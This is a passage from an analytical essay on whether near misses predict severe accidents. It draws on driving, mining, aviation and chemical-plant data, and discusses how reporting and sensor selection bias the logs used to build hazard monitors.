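The assumption fails when a driver is asleep. Alert drivers brake or steer harder as danger grows, which makes very close encounters rare. All the fitted shape parameters in the Miami study were negative, meaning that the curves have a limit, which Anis and colleagues attribute partly to drivers' capacity to respond. A sleeping driver doesn't respond, so that limit doesn't apply.

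Suppose that the 2,000 conflicts in the earlier example all involve alert drivers and follow the curve with shape −0.2, which predicts no crashes, but that a sleeping driver causes one crash a year at the same junction. The true rate is one crash a year, but the estimate is zero. More data from alert drivers would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong answer. Even if sleeping drivers also had two near misses a year, adding those two measurements to the 2,000 would hardly change the curve.

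This is probably a common problem, since Knipling's truck data included many serious crashes in which the driver took no avoiding action. Near-crashes in SHRP 2 don't include such cases, because the study defines a near-crash by a rapid evasive manoeuvre. The Miami researchers left out recordings of steady driving in a straight lane. All their near misses with kerbs and dividers happened during turns, whereas a sleeping driver is more likely to drift off a straight road.

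Continuous measurement could solve part of this problem. Time to collision falls whether or not anyone brakes, so a sensor can register a car drifting towards another even if neither driver notices. Researchers could then fit a separate curve to each type of crash. Liu and colleagues note that earlier studies have done this for rear-end, lane-change and crossing crashes. But a curve for drivers who drift out of their lane would need enough recorded drifts, which are much rarer than ordinary conflicts. In the earlier example, even 200 conflicts left estimates ranging from 0.1 to 30 crashes a year.

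## What comparisons of near misses and severe accidents have found

Extreme value estimates assume that crashes continue the pattern of near misses, and the common cause hypothesis assumes that the two start in the same way. Researchers can check these assumptions only where they have records of both crashes and near misses. Some have compared the events themselves to see whether they look alike, which developers need to know to decide whether to train or test a monitor on near misses. Others have asked whether mines, roads or airlines with more near misses also have more deaths. Developers need that evidence to decide where to install a monitor.

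### The 100-Car study

The most disputed comparison of events uses data from the 100-Car study, for which Virginia Tech fitted 100 cars around Washington, DC, with cameras, radar and motion sensors for about a year. Software flagged sudden manoeuvres and other unusual readings, and staff checked more than 110,000 of these on video. They found 761 near-crashes and 69 crashes with complete data. In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Feng Guo and three colleagues used these events to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes.

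A "crash" in this study meant any contact, even a tyre striking a kerb. Five of the 69 crashes set off an airbag or injured someone, and another seven damaged property and led to a police report. The other 57 were not reported to the police. The study can therefore show how near-crashes compare with mostly minor crashes, but it provides little direct evidence on severe accidents.

Guo and colleagues set two conditions for near-crashes to be a valid substitute for crashes. First, the two must have the same or similar causal mechanisms, which is the common cause hypothesis. Second, their numbers must be strongly associated across different settings.

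Their own invented example shows why the second condition matters. Suppose distraction is present in 10 of 15 crashes and in 50 of 150 samples of ordinary driving. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of distraction in crashes with the odds in ordinary driving, is (10/5) ÷ (50/100) = 4. Now add 45 near-crashes to the crashes:

- If there are three near-crashes for every crash, whether or not the driver was distracted, the pooled events divide 40 to 20. The odds ratio is still 4, and its 95% range narrows from 1.35–11.79 to 2.13–7.52.
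- If there are 1.5 near-crashes per crash for distracted drivers and six for attentive ones, the pooled events divide 25 to 35. The odds ratio drops to 1.43, which is too close to 1 to distinguish from no effect.

Distraction is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second, pooling near-crashes with crashes makes the estimate miss most of the danger. Pooling avoids this error only if the number of near-crashes per crash is the same in all conditions. In the earlier notation, *E*/*R*, the escalation probability divided by the recording probability, must be constant.

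### Where crashes and near-crashes agreed

In the real data, every contributing factor that appeared in crashes also appeared in near-crashes. Crashes had an average of 2.04 out of six possible factors, such as distraction, bad weather and an obstructed view, while near-crashes had 2.14. The weather, lighting and road surface conditions that had more near-crashes also tended to have more crashes. For weather, Knipling puts the correlation at 0.99, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none.

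Such a high correlation is unsurprising because most driving takes place in clear weather on dry roads, where events of almost any kind will be most common. The correlation for road surfaces was also about 0.99, even though the number of near-crashes per crash fell from 13 on dry roads to between seven and eight on wet roads and only one on snow.

It is more informative to compare both kinds of event with ordinary driving, which the researchers sampled in about 17,000 six-second segments. The shares below follow from their published counts:

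| Factor | Crashes | Near-crashes | Ordinary driving | Odds ratio, crashes only | Odds ratio, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drowsy driver | 20% | 13% | 3% | 7.12 | 4.32 |
| Complex distraction, such as dialling a phone | 7% | 6% | 1% | 5.58 | 4.29 |
| Road not dry | 26% | 14% | 10% | 3.11 | 1.56 |
| Bad weather | 13% | 8% | 8% | 1.79 | 1.12 |
| Not daylight | 38% | 34% | 30% | 1.40 | 1.21 |

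Drowsiness and distraction were much more common in both crashes and near-crashes than in ordinary driving. But the road surface and weather in near-crashes were more like those in ordinary driving than those in crashes. The researchers suggest that poor conditions leave less room for mistakes, so an error that would cause a near-crash on a dry road causes a crash on ice. That is a difference in *E*. A builder could learn a lot about tired drivers from these near-crashes but would badly underestimate the danger of slippery roads.

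Pooling lowered the odds ratio for all five factors. Near-crashes outnumbered crashes by eleven to one, so the pooled figures mostly describe near-crashes. The researchers accept this bias because pooling makes the estimates more precise. For drowsiness, for example, it narrows the 95% range from 3.9–12.9 to 3.5–5.4. They also argue that because the bias was always downward, a pooled estimate can serve as a lower bound on the true risk.

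Their own traffic data show that this rule doesn't always hold. Traffic was flowing freely in 59% of the crashes but only 32% of the near-crashes. The odds ratio for busier traffic would therefore be about three times as high if it were estimated from near-crashes instead of crashes. Cars in dense traffic often have to brake close behind one another, which produces many near-crashes but relatively few crashes. A builder who treated every near-miss estimate as a lower bound would overestimate the danger of busy roads.

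### Knipling's rereading

Knipling drew the opposite conclusion from the same tables by looking at how the events began. The study sorted the events by 54 precipitating factors, such as another vehicle turning across the driver's path. Across these factors, the numbers of crashes and near-crashes had a correlation of only 0.18. Near-crashes most often began with a vehicle ahead slowing down, which preceded 175 near-crashes and no crashes. Crashes most often began with the driver drifting over the right edge of the road, which preceded 14 crashes and 21 near-crashes.

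Near-crashes matched crashes better in broader categories, with a correlation of 0.44 across types of conflict, such as a conflict with a vehicle ahead or with a pedestrian. But near-crashes were much more like "incidents", the mildest events in the data. Knipling and af Wåhlberg report in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that the correlation between those two groups across types of conflict was 0.96.

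Like the figure of 0.99, the figure of 0.18 depends heavily on one large category. It rises to 0.41 without the 175 near-crashes behind slowing vehicles. Also, with only 69 crashes spread over 54 categories, most categories have one crash or none, so a close match is unlikely even if the underlying causes are the same.

Knipling found that events involving a single moving vehicle, including collisions with objects and parked cars, made up 54% of the crashes but only 7.8% of the near-crashes. This matters because single-vehicle crashes tend to have different causes from collisions between vehicles. Knipling and af Wåhlberg compared the immediate causes of single-vehicle and multi-vehicle crashes in a national study of crashes and another of truck crashes, and found correlations of −0.35 and −0.15. By contrast, the causes of single-vehicle crashes in one study had a correlation of 0.67 with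 those in the other.

However, most of the single-vehicle crashes in the 100-Car study were trivial. They made up 35 of the 57 crashes that never reached the police, but only two of the 12 that did. Eight of those 12 (67%) were collisions with a vehicle in front or behind, and the same kinds of conflict made up 59% of the near-crashes. In this respect, near-crashes resembled the more serious crashes more closely than the minor ones. Twelve crashes are too few to rely on, but the larger SHRP 2 driving study had a similar pattern. According to Knipling and af Wåhlberg, rear-end collisions made up 54% of that study's 98 most severe crashes and 12% of its 597 minor contacts. Vehicles leaving the road accounted for 12% of the severe crashes and 64% of the minor contacts.

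The resemblance between near-crashes and crashes probably doesn't extend to fatal ones. In US government figures that Knipling and af Wåhlberg cite, the shares of crashes that involve a single vehicle, alcohol or speeding all rise sharply towards the fatal end of the severity scale. Another estimate is that drowsy drivers make up 3% of drivers in crashes without injuries, 8% in injury crashes and 15% in fatal ones. In South Australia, researchers found extreme or illegal behaviour in 66% of fatal crashes and 18% of non-fatal ones. These figures are consistent with Virginia Tech's 2026 severity ratings, which supported using near-crashes as a substitute for moderate and severe crashes but left doubt about using them for extreme ones.

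The mix of near-crashes also depends on which events researchers choose to record. Single-vehicle events were underrepresented among the 100-Car near-crashes but heavily overrepresented in a 2016 study of trucks, where they made up 81% of recorded events, compared with 21% of truck crashes reported to police.

Matching near-crashes to a single type of crash, as Knipling recommends, helps but doesn't make the ratio of near-crashes to crashes constant. In conflicts with a vehicle ahead, the 100-Car study recorded 334 near-crashes and eight crashes on dry roads, or about 42 near-crashes per crash, and 46 near-crashes and seven crashes on other surfaces, or fewer than seven per crash. A builder who used hard braking to study rear-end collisions would still have to give braking on wet or icy roads about six times the weight of braking on dry roads.

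### Is failing to react a cause?

Drivers reacted to the danger in 66% of the crashes and 95% of the near-crashes. The gap was widest in conflicts with a vehicle ahead. Among conflicts of this type for which the study tabulated a reaction, the driver did nothing in nine of the 14 crashes, but braked, steered or did something else to avoid a collision in all 377 near-crashes.

Part of this gap comes from the definition of a near-crash, which requires an evasive manoeuvre. A driver who looked up from a phone to find that the car ahead had already moved off wouldn't appear in the data.

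Guo and colleagues argue that the gap is not evidence of different causes. They use "causes" to mean the risk factors that create a dangerous situation, such as drowsiness or a wet road. The driver's last response comes later and determines how the event ends. If two drivers look down at their phones just as the traffic ahead stops, and only one looks up in time to brake, the danger still arose in the same way for both.

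Knipling replies that missing or faulty reactions are among the main things crash investigators count as causes. Three of the four main categories in a standard classification of driver error concern reactions: the driver couldn't react (because they were asleep, for example), didn't recognise the danger in time, or responded badly. Together these three accounted for 65% of the known driver errors in the national truck study and 63% in a national survey of crashes, so leaving out reactions would exclude most of the errors that investigators identify.

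The dispute is partly about terminology, because Guo and colleagues count only the causes of *D*, the chance of a dangerous event, while Knipling also counts the causes of *E*. It is also partly about whether whatever stops drivers from reacting in crashes is present in near-crashes too, which is a factual question. If it is present, a builder can study it in near-crashes.

In the study's data, drowsiness and complex distraction both occurred in near-crashes, though less often than in crashes, so the causes of failing to react weren't unique to crashes. The degree of inattention could still differ between the two. Like the codes in Wright's railway test, these categories don't separate mild from extreme cases, so a slightly drowsy driver and one fast asleep might both count as "drowsy". Knipling's truck data showed that sleeping drivers seldom appear among near-crashes.

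### Drivers and mines with more near misses

Crashes could differ from near-crashes and still happen to the same people or in the same places. Reckless drivers may have more of both, for instance. In the 100-Car study, each additional near-crash a driver had was associated with 23% more crashes. But the model didn't adjust for how far people drove, and people who drive more have more opportunities for both. Knipling adds that a single habit, such as speeding, could explain the association even if crashes and near-crashes don't have the same range of causes.

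Yorio and Moore had far more data and used deaths as the outcome. They followed 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether the events at a mine in one year predicted at least one death there the next. The mines had 668 years with a death between them, counting each mine separately. The first two columns of figures below show how much each additional event multiplied the odds of a death, first alone and then after controlling for hours worked and the other types of event. The last two show the average number of events per 200,000 hours worked:

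| Type of event | Odds ratio alone | Odds ratio with controls | Rate before a year with a death | Rate before a year without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 3.62 | 1.70 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.44 | 0.87 |
| Event without injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.21 | 0.18 |

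Each additional event without injury raised the odds of a death the next year by 8%, or by 2% with the controls. Most of the reduction probably reflects mine size, since larger mines have more events of every kind. In the model with controls, doubling the hours worked raised the odds of a death by about 70%, as much as 27 additional events without injury. The number of people working at a mine would be a better predictor of a death there the next year than its near-miss log.

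Even so, the 2% is notable because the two types of lesser injury had no significant effect once the controls were included. Before a year with a death, mines also had nearly seven times the usual rate of events without injury, but only about twice the usual rate of injuries with lost or restricted days. If severity alone determined how well an event predicts deaths, events without injury should have been the worst predictors.

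This is probably because the near misses were unusually serious. Mines have to report an event without injury only if it is on a list of serious ones, which includes explosions, failures of hoisting equipment and fires that burn for more than 30 minutes. About 75% of the reports concerned falls of rock or coal from a roof or working face, which could easily have killed someone. The list was so selective that mines reported fewer events without injury (22,140) than injuries with lost or restricted days (99,643), the reverse of Heinrich's triangle. The result therefore supports keeping near misses that could have been fatal, but is much weaker evidence for collecting every minor mishap.

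Another possible explanation is that an event without injury partly indicates that a mine is underground, where the work is more dangerous anyway. Roof falls happen underground, and nearly half of the mines in the study produced sand and gravel, which usually comes from open pits. The model had no term for the type of mine. Yorio and Moore conclude that mines can reduce the chance of a death by reducing less severe events. That may be true, but their data show only that the two are correlated. Some mines may also have failed to report events.

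### Hard braking and crashes on the same road

Researchers can now use data from phones and connected cars to compare near misses and crashes across whole states. *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include Guo of the 100-Car comparison, used hard-braking events that Google collected through Android Auto, its software for connecting a phone to a car. It matched these events with ten years of police-reported crashes on about 100,000 road sections in California and 65,000 in Virginia. Hard braking appeared on 18 times as many sections as crashes did.

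The researchers controlled for the type of road, the number of lanes, ramps and bends. Sections with more hard braking per mile had higher crash rates in both states, but the relationship was much stronger in Virginia, where the coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23, than in California, where it was 0.02. If the logarithm is natural, as is usual in such models, doubling the braking rate is associated with about 17% more crashes in Virginia and 1.4% more in California. Both coefficients are statistically significant, though California's is significant mainly because the sample was so large.

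The researchers suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits differ between the states. Whatever the reason, a city planner couldn't use the Virginia relationship to predict crashes in California. In the earlier formulas, *E*/*R* for hard braking evidently varies from place to place.

Their case study illustrates how little hard braking itself may add to a prediction of crashes. At a junction of two busy California freeways, where traffic joining and leaving must cross within about 100 metres, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway. The section had over 80 crashes in ten years. But with the model's coefficient of 0.02, 70 times the braking is associated with only about 9% more crashes. In the same model, the presence of a ramp more than triples the expected number of crashes, so an engineer could have identified this section as dangerous from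 a map.

The braking data came from September 2025 and the crashes from several earlier years, so the study can't show that a rise in hard braking precedes a rise in crashes. The researchers acknowledge that such data can reveal only the effects of things that change slowly, such as road layout and local driving habits. The study also counted every crash that police recorded, most of which presumably killed nobody, so it doesn't establish that hard braking predicts deaths, even in Virginia.

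### Airlines with more incidents

In aviation, one comparison found no positive relationship. Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang examined major American jet airlines from January 1990 to March 1996 in Flight Safety Foundation's *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (2000). For each airline they calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They compared this with the airline's rate of non-fatal events:

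| Non-fatal events counted | Correlation with passengers' risk of death |
|---|---|
| Incidents only | −0.10 |
| Incidents and accidents | −0.21 |
| Accidents only | −0.29 |
| Serious accidents only | −0.34 |

Passengers had a slightly lower risk of death on airlines with more non-fatal events. Counting only the more serious events made this correlation more negative, the opposite of what filtering near misses by severity is meant to achieve. Between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, reported incidents and accidents per flight doubled at the major domestic airlines, while passengers' risk of death fell by two-thirds. Barnett and Wang conclude that non-fatal events don't help measure an airline's current safety, although they still think safety professionals should learn from every one.

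Their own analysis of deaths gives a reason to doubt the comparison between airlines. The seven large airlines with long-standing national networks, and a few that closed, had only 15 accidents with passenger deaths in 44.7 million flights from 1987 to 1996. USAir had the worst record, but even if all the airlines had been equally safe, there was an 11% chance that the unluckiest would do as badly. USAir's risk had also gone from about a fifth of the others' in the previous decade to about five times theirs, a reversal that luck explains better than any lasting difference in safety.

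If the airlines hardly differed in their true risk of a fatal crash, no measure of near misses could have predicted which would have one. With only ten airlines, a correlation would also have to be stronger than about 0.63, positive or negative, to be unlikely to arise by chance, and none of these comes close. The figures don't support ranking airlines by their incidents, but they are also too weak to show that incidents and deaths are unrelated.

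### The collision near Washington

A large number of near misses can indicate where a severe accident might happen. On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and an Army helicopter collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) then reviewed earlier encounters between airliners and helicopters near the airport. In March, KBIA (2025) reported that the NTSB had counted 944,179 commercial operations and 15,214 "close-proximity events" from October 2021 to December 2024. In 85 of these events, about two a month, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically.

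The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said the figures came from a voluntary reporting system that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) "could have used any time", according to FlightGlobal. The board ultimately found, in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, that the FAA had not sufficiently analysed the repeated close encounters or acted on them in time. The agency had also ignored recommendations from local air traffic controllers and warnings from other helicopter operators. The board listed the placement of a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path as part of the probable cause. The route was there throughout the 39 months of the count, so it is the kind of lasting cause that counting near misses can reveal.

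This is still one case, and investigators examined it because it ended in a collision. Judging how strong a warning the 85 events were would require similar counts from airports that have had no collision.

The count also couldn't have identified the evening the aircraft would collide. *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026) describes several details specific to that night. The controller told the helicopter crew that the jet was "circling" to a different runway, but poor radio reception cut out the word. One controller was handling both helicopters and airliners, and had 12 aircraft on frequency about 90 seconds before the collision. The controller then told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked most of the instruction.

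The tower's automatic conflict alert, a simple hazard monitor, sounded a little over 20 seconds before the collision. The controller asked whether the crew could see the jet, and they said they could. Homendy explains that in earlier encounters pilots had so often kept clear of other aircraft by sight that the controller probably didn't expect a conflict.

### From dangerous places to dangerous events

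The mining data show how much these two kinds of prediction can differ. Mines that had a death averaged 1.76 events without injury in the previous year, compared with 0.12 at the others. But there were only 668 fatal years, so about 95% of the 22,140 events happened at mines that had no death in the following year. An inspector could sensibly visit the mines with the most roof falls first, but would have little idea which roof fall would be followed by a death.

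Near misses and severe accidents can also be correlated across places without resembling each other. Suppose a city's busiest junctions have the most rear-end near misses and the most pedestrian deaths, simply because they have the most traffic. The city could correctly use the near misses to decide which junctions to watch. But a monitor trained on them would learn about cars braking behind other cars, and its training data might include no pedestrians in danger.

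Near misses can also be useful for training a monitor but misleading as a measure of danger. Two junctions might have identical near misses, except that traffic moves at 30 miles per hour at one and 60 at the other. The near misses at both could be good training examples, because they develop in the same way as the crashes. But equal numbers of near misses would make the junctions look equally dangerous, although a collision at the faster one is far more likely to kill.

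A city can therefore use counts of near misses to decide where to install monitors, provided it has checked those counts against accidents in similar places. The hard-braking results suggest that these places may have to be in the same state. The counts don't show that a monitor will recognise a fatal event. To show that, a builder needs comparisons like those in the 100-Car study, but with severe accidents in place of kerb strikes, broken down by type of event and by conditions such as road surface.

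## Which near misses go unreported or unrecorded

The 100-Car study could compare crashes only with the near-crashes that its instruments recorded. All near-miss data have this limit, because somebody has to report an event or a sensor has to capture it. The probability that a near miss is recorded, *R*, varies with who was involved, whether the event left any damage, what people think a report is for, and where the sensors point. If *R* were the same for every kind of near miss, a log would show each kind in its true proportion, and a builder could ignore the missing events.

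### Diaries at a chemical plant

Researchers need a second record of the same work to find out what a log leaves out. In *Checking for Biases in Incident Reporting*, van der Schaaf and Kanse (2004) obtained one by asking operators at a Dutch chemical plant with 200 employees to keep diaries.

When the researchers reanalysed 50 of the plant's reports of failures that somebody had put right in time, they found hardly any in which the reporter had made the original mistake. The reporting system otherwise seemed to work well. It had run for about seven years, promised reporters freedom from punishment, and received about two reports a day.

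They then recruited 21 of the 24 operators on one of the plant's five shifts. For 15 working days, operators filled in a short form whenever they noticed they had corrected one of their own errors. The form asked what the error was, what it could have led to, how they had recovered, and whether they would normally have reported it. Managers didn't see the forms.

The diaries contained 33 recoveries, and the operators said they would have reported three of them. That puts *R* for this kind of near miss at about 9%, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 24%. If the other shifts were similar, operators across the plant were correcting six or seven of their own errors a day, about three times the daily number of reports of all kinds. The true *R* may be lower, since operators probably forgot to fill in some forms, and people don't always report what they say they would.

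On average, the operators judged that the missing events could have had consequences as serious as those of the incidents people normally reported. But the missing events left less to deal with afterwards. Of the 50 database events, 20 led to minor repair costs, and in 14 the hazard persisted for a significant time before anyone corrected it. Only one of the 33 diary events led to repair costs, and four others caused a small delay or loss of production. At this plant, *R* therefore seems to have depended more on an event's actual aftermath than on its potential consequences.

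Such a log leaves out most of the errors that operators caught cleanly, so using it to estimate the escalation probability, *E*, would make operators seem much worse at recovering from mistakes than they are.

### Blame, immunity and quotas

Two coders found 32 reasons for not reporting in the operators' forms and sorted them into categories. Operators wrote that the event taught nothing new, that the system wasn't meant for such events, that they had fully recovered, or that it had no consequences. One explained, "I made the mistake and recovery myself." None of the operators mentioned fear or shame, which some of the plant's managers had expected to be the reason.

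In the research that van der Schaaf and Kanse reviewed, people had four main reasons for not reporting incidents: they feared punishment or embarrassment, believed managers would do nothing, accepted incidents as part of the job, or thought a report would take too much time. One study they cite suggests that flight crews are less likely to report an error if nobody else saw it. Another found that health workers are more likely to report an incident when it has harmed a patient, and that near misses are likely to go unreported.

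Immunity from punishment addresses only the first of these reasons, and it can introduce another bias. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System collects voluntary, confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it promptly. A pilot who has strayed from an assigned altitude therefore has more reason to file than one who had a narrow escape without breaking a rule. The system's counts are at best a minimum, and NASA warns that they can't show how common a problem is, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

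Bonuses and quotas distort reporting in opposite directions. A crew that earns a bonus for a month without incidents has a reason to hide them, especially those that left no visible damage. Many shipping companies have instead set quotas for reports of near misses or hazards. A quota produces more reports, but a sailor who needs one more to meet it is likely to choose something that is easy to describe and embarrasses nobody. *R* may therefore not rise for events that are embarrassing or hard to describe.

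### Near misses that look like successes

People can't report a near miss if they don't recognise it as one. In *Near-miss organizational learning in nursing within a tertiary hospital*, a survey of 349 nurses, only 33% correctly identified a near miss. Another 42% called it a hazard, and 25% chose one of two labels for more serious events. About half said they rarely or never reported near misses, although the nurses' average score for intending to report was 4.13, presumably out of 5. This is another reason to suspect that the operators' three in 33 was too high.

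Near misses are hard to recognize partly because they end well. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, define a near miss as an event in which chance helped to prevent failure. They asked students, and NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager similarly for the near miss and the success, but significantly differently for the failure. They had judged the manager by the outcome, even though luck had contributed to it.

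Their later experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one, according to the study's online supplement, all participants received the same data on failures, but only one group read an extra paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, participants who knew of a near miss tended to choose the riskier option. They felt safer, though they didn't necessarily think failure was less likely.

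Expertise doesn't seem to prevent people from discounting near misses. Newswise describes a study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin in which participants who had escaped flood damage by chance bought less flood insurance than other participants. The effect appeared among specialists in risk and natural disasters as well as the general public.

Signs of harm affect how people respond to a near miss. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) told some participants about an earlier hurricane that had nearly struck. Participants who learned of a near miss without bad consequences were less likely to protect themselves than those who knew of no near miss or those who learned of one with vivid negative details.

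These experiments measured judgements and choices, not reports, but people who regard an event as a success have little reason to report it. Together with the diaries, the experiments suggest that *R* is especially low when luck prevented the harm and the event left no trace. Some of these events have a high *E*. For example, a load that falls from a crane and lands on bare ground a metre from a worker may leave nothing to repair.

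### What sensors leave out

Sensors can record a near miss without anyone having to recognise it or decide to report it, but someone still chooses where to put the sensors and which recordings to keep. McClafferty and Walker describe how SHRP 2, a large American driving study, selected near-crashes. Software searched the data for triggers such as hard braking, sharp steering and a short time to collision. Reviewers then checked each candidate and kept it as a near-crash only if someone had needed to take rapid evasive action. They also excluded conflicts that a driver had created deliberately, unless something unexpected followed.

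A sensor's recording probability, *R*, is the product of three chances: that the event happens where the sensor can detect it, that it then sets off the trigger, and that a reviewer then keeps it. If these are 80%, 50% and 90%, *R* is 36%. If any of the three is zero for some kind of event, that kind will never appear in the data.

Many near misses can go unrecorded because no sensor covers the place where they happen. All the cars in the 100-Car study had radar at the front and rear, but only 20 had it at the sides. In a warehouse, a fixed camera may film an open aisle but miss the blind corner behind the racking, where a driver and a pedestrian are most likely to surprise each other.

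A trigger set to record braking of 0.5 *g* (half the acceleration of gravity) or more can fail to record near misses in slow traffic. A car moving at 2 metres per second can stop in less than a metre with gentle braking of 0.25 *g*. At 20 metres per second, the same braking takes about 80 metres. A driver in a queue can therefore come very close to the car ahead without braking hard enough to set off the trigger.

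### A statistical check of the 100-Car near-crashes

In *Selection bias in naturalistic driving studies*, Jonasson, Rootzén and Zholud tested whether such selection had distorted the 100-Car data. They looked at events in which the instrumented car hit or nearly hit the vehicle ahead. If the near-crashes were a fair sample, extrapolating from them to the point of contact should predict about as many crashes as the study recorded.

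There were 384 near-crashes of this kind, but for only 29 was the radar signal good enough to calculate the lowest time to collision. The researchers gave these times a minus sign, so that larger values meant closer calls and contact was at zero. They then fitted the generalised extreme value distribution, which describes the most extreme value in each of many batches of measurements. Here, each near-crash was a batch and its closest moment was the extreme. The chance that an event gets no closer than *z* is

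*G*(*z*) = exp(−(1 + ξ(*z* − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ))

The location μ shows where most of the closest moments lie, and σ and ξ are again the scale and the shape. The estimates were −1.21 seconds for μ, 0.21 for σ and −0.096 for ξ. The chance of contact is 1 − *G*(0), and the calculation has three steps:

1. The expression in the inner brackets is 1 − 0.096 × 1.21/0.21, or about 0.447.
2. Raising it to the power 1/0.096 gives about 0.00023, which is also very nearly the chance of contact.
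3. Multiplying by the 398 near-crashes and crashes gives about 0.09 expected crashes.

The study had recorded 14, more than 150 times as many.

The researchers give a 95% range of 0.07 to 0.09, which is implausibly narrow for a curve fitted to 29 measurements. Changing only the curve's shape parameter, from −0.096 to zero, would raise the prediction to about 1.25. That is still less than a tenth of the crashes that occurred, so the gap between predicted and actual crashes doesn't depend on the exact curve.

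All but two of the crashes happened in stop-and-go traffic, while all 29 near-crashes happened at higher speeds. The braking threshold may explain some of this difference. The radar may too, because the researchers had to leave out 355 near-crashes, which might have included more from slow traffic.

The researchers also tested whether near-crashes that came closer to contact had more extreme features, such as higher speed. They estimated a number that is 1 when two extremes are independent and approaches 0 when they always occur together. It was 1.00 for speed, variation in forward acceleration, and the time the driver spent looking away in a three-second window. Only a glance away from the road that overlapped with the event showed signs of a connection, and just 12 of the near-crashes clearly involved such a glance.

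The published version, *Internal validation of near-crashes in naturalistic driving studies* (Jonasson and Rootzén, 2014), reports that both methods found a "severe discrepancy" between the crashes and the near-crashes. But it concludes that the crashes, not the near-crashes, were of little use for improving safety. That makes sense if most of the crashes were minor bumps in queuing traffic. Someone building a monitor to prevent fatal rear-end collisions might learn more from near-crashes at speed. The study had no data on fatal collisions, so it can't show how well either sample represents them.

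Extreme value estimates have done better with some other data. Jonasson and colleagues describe a study of a 2.3-mile stretch of American highway that used all 117 passes by instrumented cars, rather than a set selected by a trigger. The measurements implied 12 road departures a year, while the actual average was 1.8 road-departure crashes. Both figures could be right, since many cars that leave the road don't crash. For rear-end collisions, Åsljung's *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* found that estimates from a 250,000-kilometre field test were reasonable compared with crash statistics.

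But measuring without a trigger doesn't guarantee a good estimate. Jonasson and colleagues also present a study in which researchers measured gaps between crossing vehicles at 12 junctions around Lafayette, Indiana. For one junction, the model predicted 387 daytime right-angle collisions over four years, on a chart whose scale stops at 50. Jonasson and colleagues conclude that selection bias has no single answer and that each kind of near-crash, vehicle and study needs its own analysis.

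### When the count goes up

A rise in recorded near misses can mean more danger, better recording or both. Suppose a site has 100 dangerous events one year and records 10% of them. The next year, managers fix some hazards and encourage people to report. Dangerous events fall to 80, but the share recorded doubles to 20%, so the log grows from 10 entries to 16. Judging by the log, a monitor installed between the two years would seem to have made the site more dangerous.

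A falling count of near misses can be just as misleading, because it may reflect weaker reporting rather than fewer problems. Design World reports research by a scholar, Madsen, who found that NASA catalogued near misses better when its leaders stressed safety and the importance of its projects. The space shuttle Columbia, which was lost after foam debris struck it, launched during a period of low reporting.

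A second source can help show whether a rise in reports reflects more near misses or more reporting. If reports double while a camera with unchanged settings keeps detecting the same number of close approaches, the change is probably in the reporting. The comparison fails if somebody has moved the camera or adjusted its threshold, so builders need to record such changes.

### What a monitor learns from an incomplete log

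The bias carries over into any monitor trained on the log. Suppose two crews face the same dangers, but the day crew reports half its near misses and the night crew a tenth. A monitor trained to predict the next report would rate the day crew's work as five times as dangerous. A camera-based monitor might learn to associate daylight with danger, because most of its near-miss examples would come from the day shift.

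Written reports raise similar problems. In *Machine Learning-Based Automated Classification of Worker-Reported Safety Reports in Construction*, Bugalia, Tarani and colleagues (2022) trained software to sort workers' reports from a building site in Kuwait into unsafe acts, unsafe conditions and good observations. Their logistic regression models, a simple statistical method, reached an F1 score of 0.79 (F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1). The software had trouble telling unsafe acts from unsafe conditions. Bugalia and colleagues warn that language barriers and limited safety awareness can affect both what workers write and the categories they choose. They also note that classifiers in earlier studies did better on categories that made up a large share of the data. Under-reporting a type of danger therefore tends to make a classifier worse at recognizing it.

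Unrecorded near misses do further damage if the builder treats everything outside the log as safe. At an *R* of 10%, nine out of ten dangerous events would then be labeled safe in the training data. The same mistake makes tests understate the monitor's precision. Suppose a monitor flags 80 of 100 dangerous events and raises 20 false alarms, so its true precision is 80%. If the log contains only ten of the events and the monitor flagged eight of those, the other 72 correct alarms would count as false, and its measured precision would be 8%. Raising the alarm threshold in response would make the monitor worse.

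### Reviewing a random sample

The most direct way to estimate *R* is to choose stretches of footage at random, have people watch all of them, and check how many of the near misses they find are in the log. Because the footage is chosen at random, neither triggers nor people's willingness to report affects which near misses the reviewers can find.

Suppose a warehouse records 10,000 hours of footage a year, with one near miss every 50 hours on average. Reviewers who watched 500 randomly chosen hours would expect to find ten. If four of those ten were in the log, the estimate of *R* would be 40%, with a 95% range of about 12% to 74%. This estimate is rough, but a sample of this size would be enough to detect a log that omitted nearly all near misses.

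Reviewers must watch more footage to find rarer types of near miss. If a type happens once in 5,000 hours, the same review has only about a 10% chance of finding even one. The 100-Car study's 19,616 annotated six-second segments add up to less than 33 hours of driving. Reviewers can sample dangerous places or hours more often if they record the probability of choosing each stretch and weight the results accordingly. They will still miss anything that happened outside the camera's view.

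### Comparing two incomplete records

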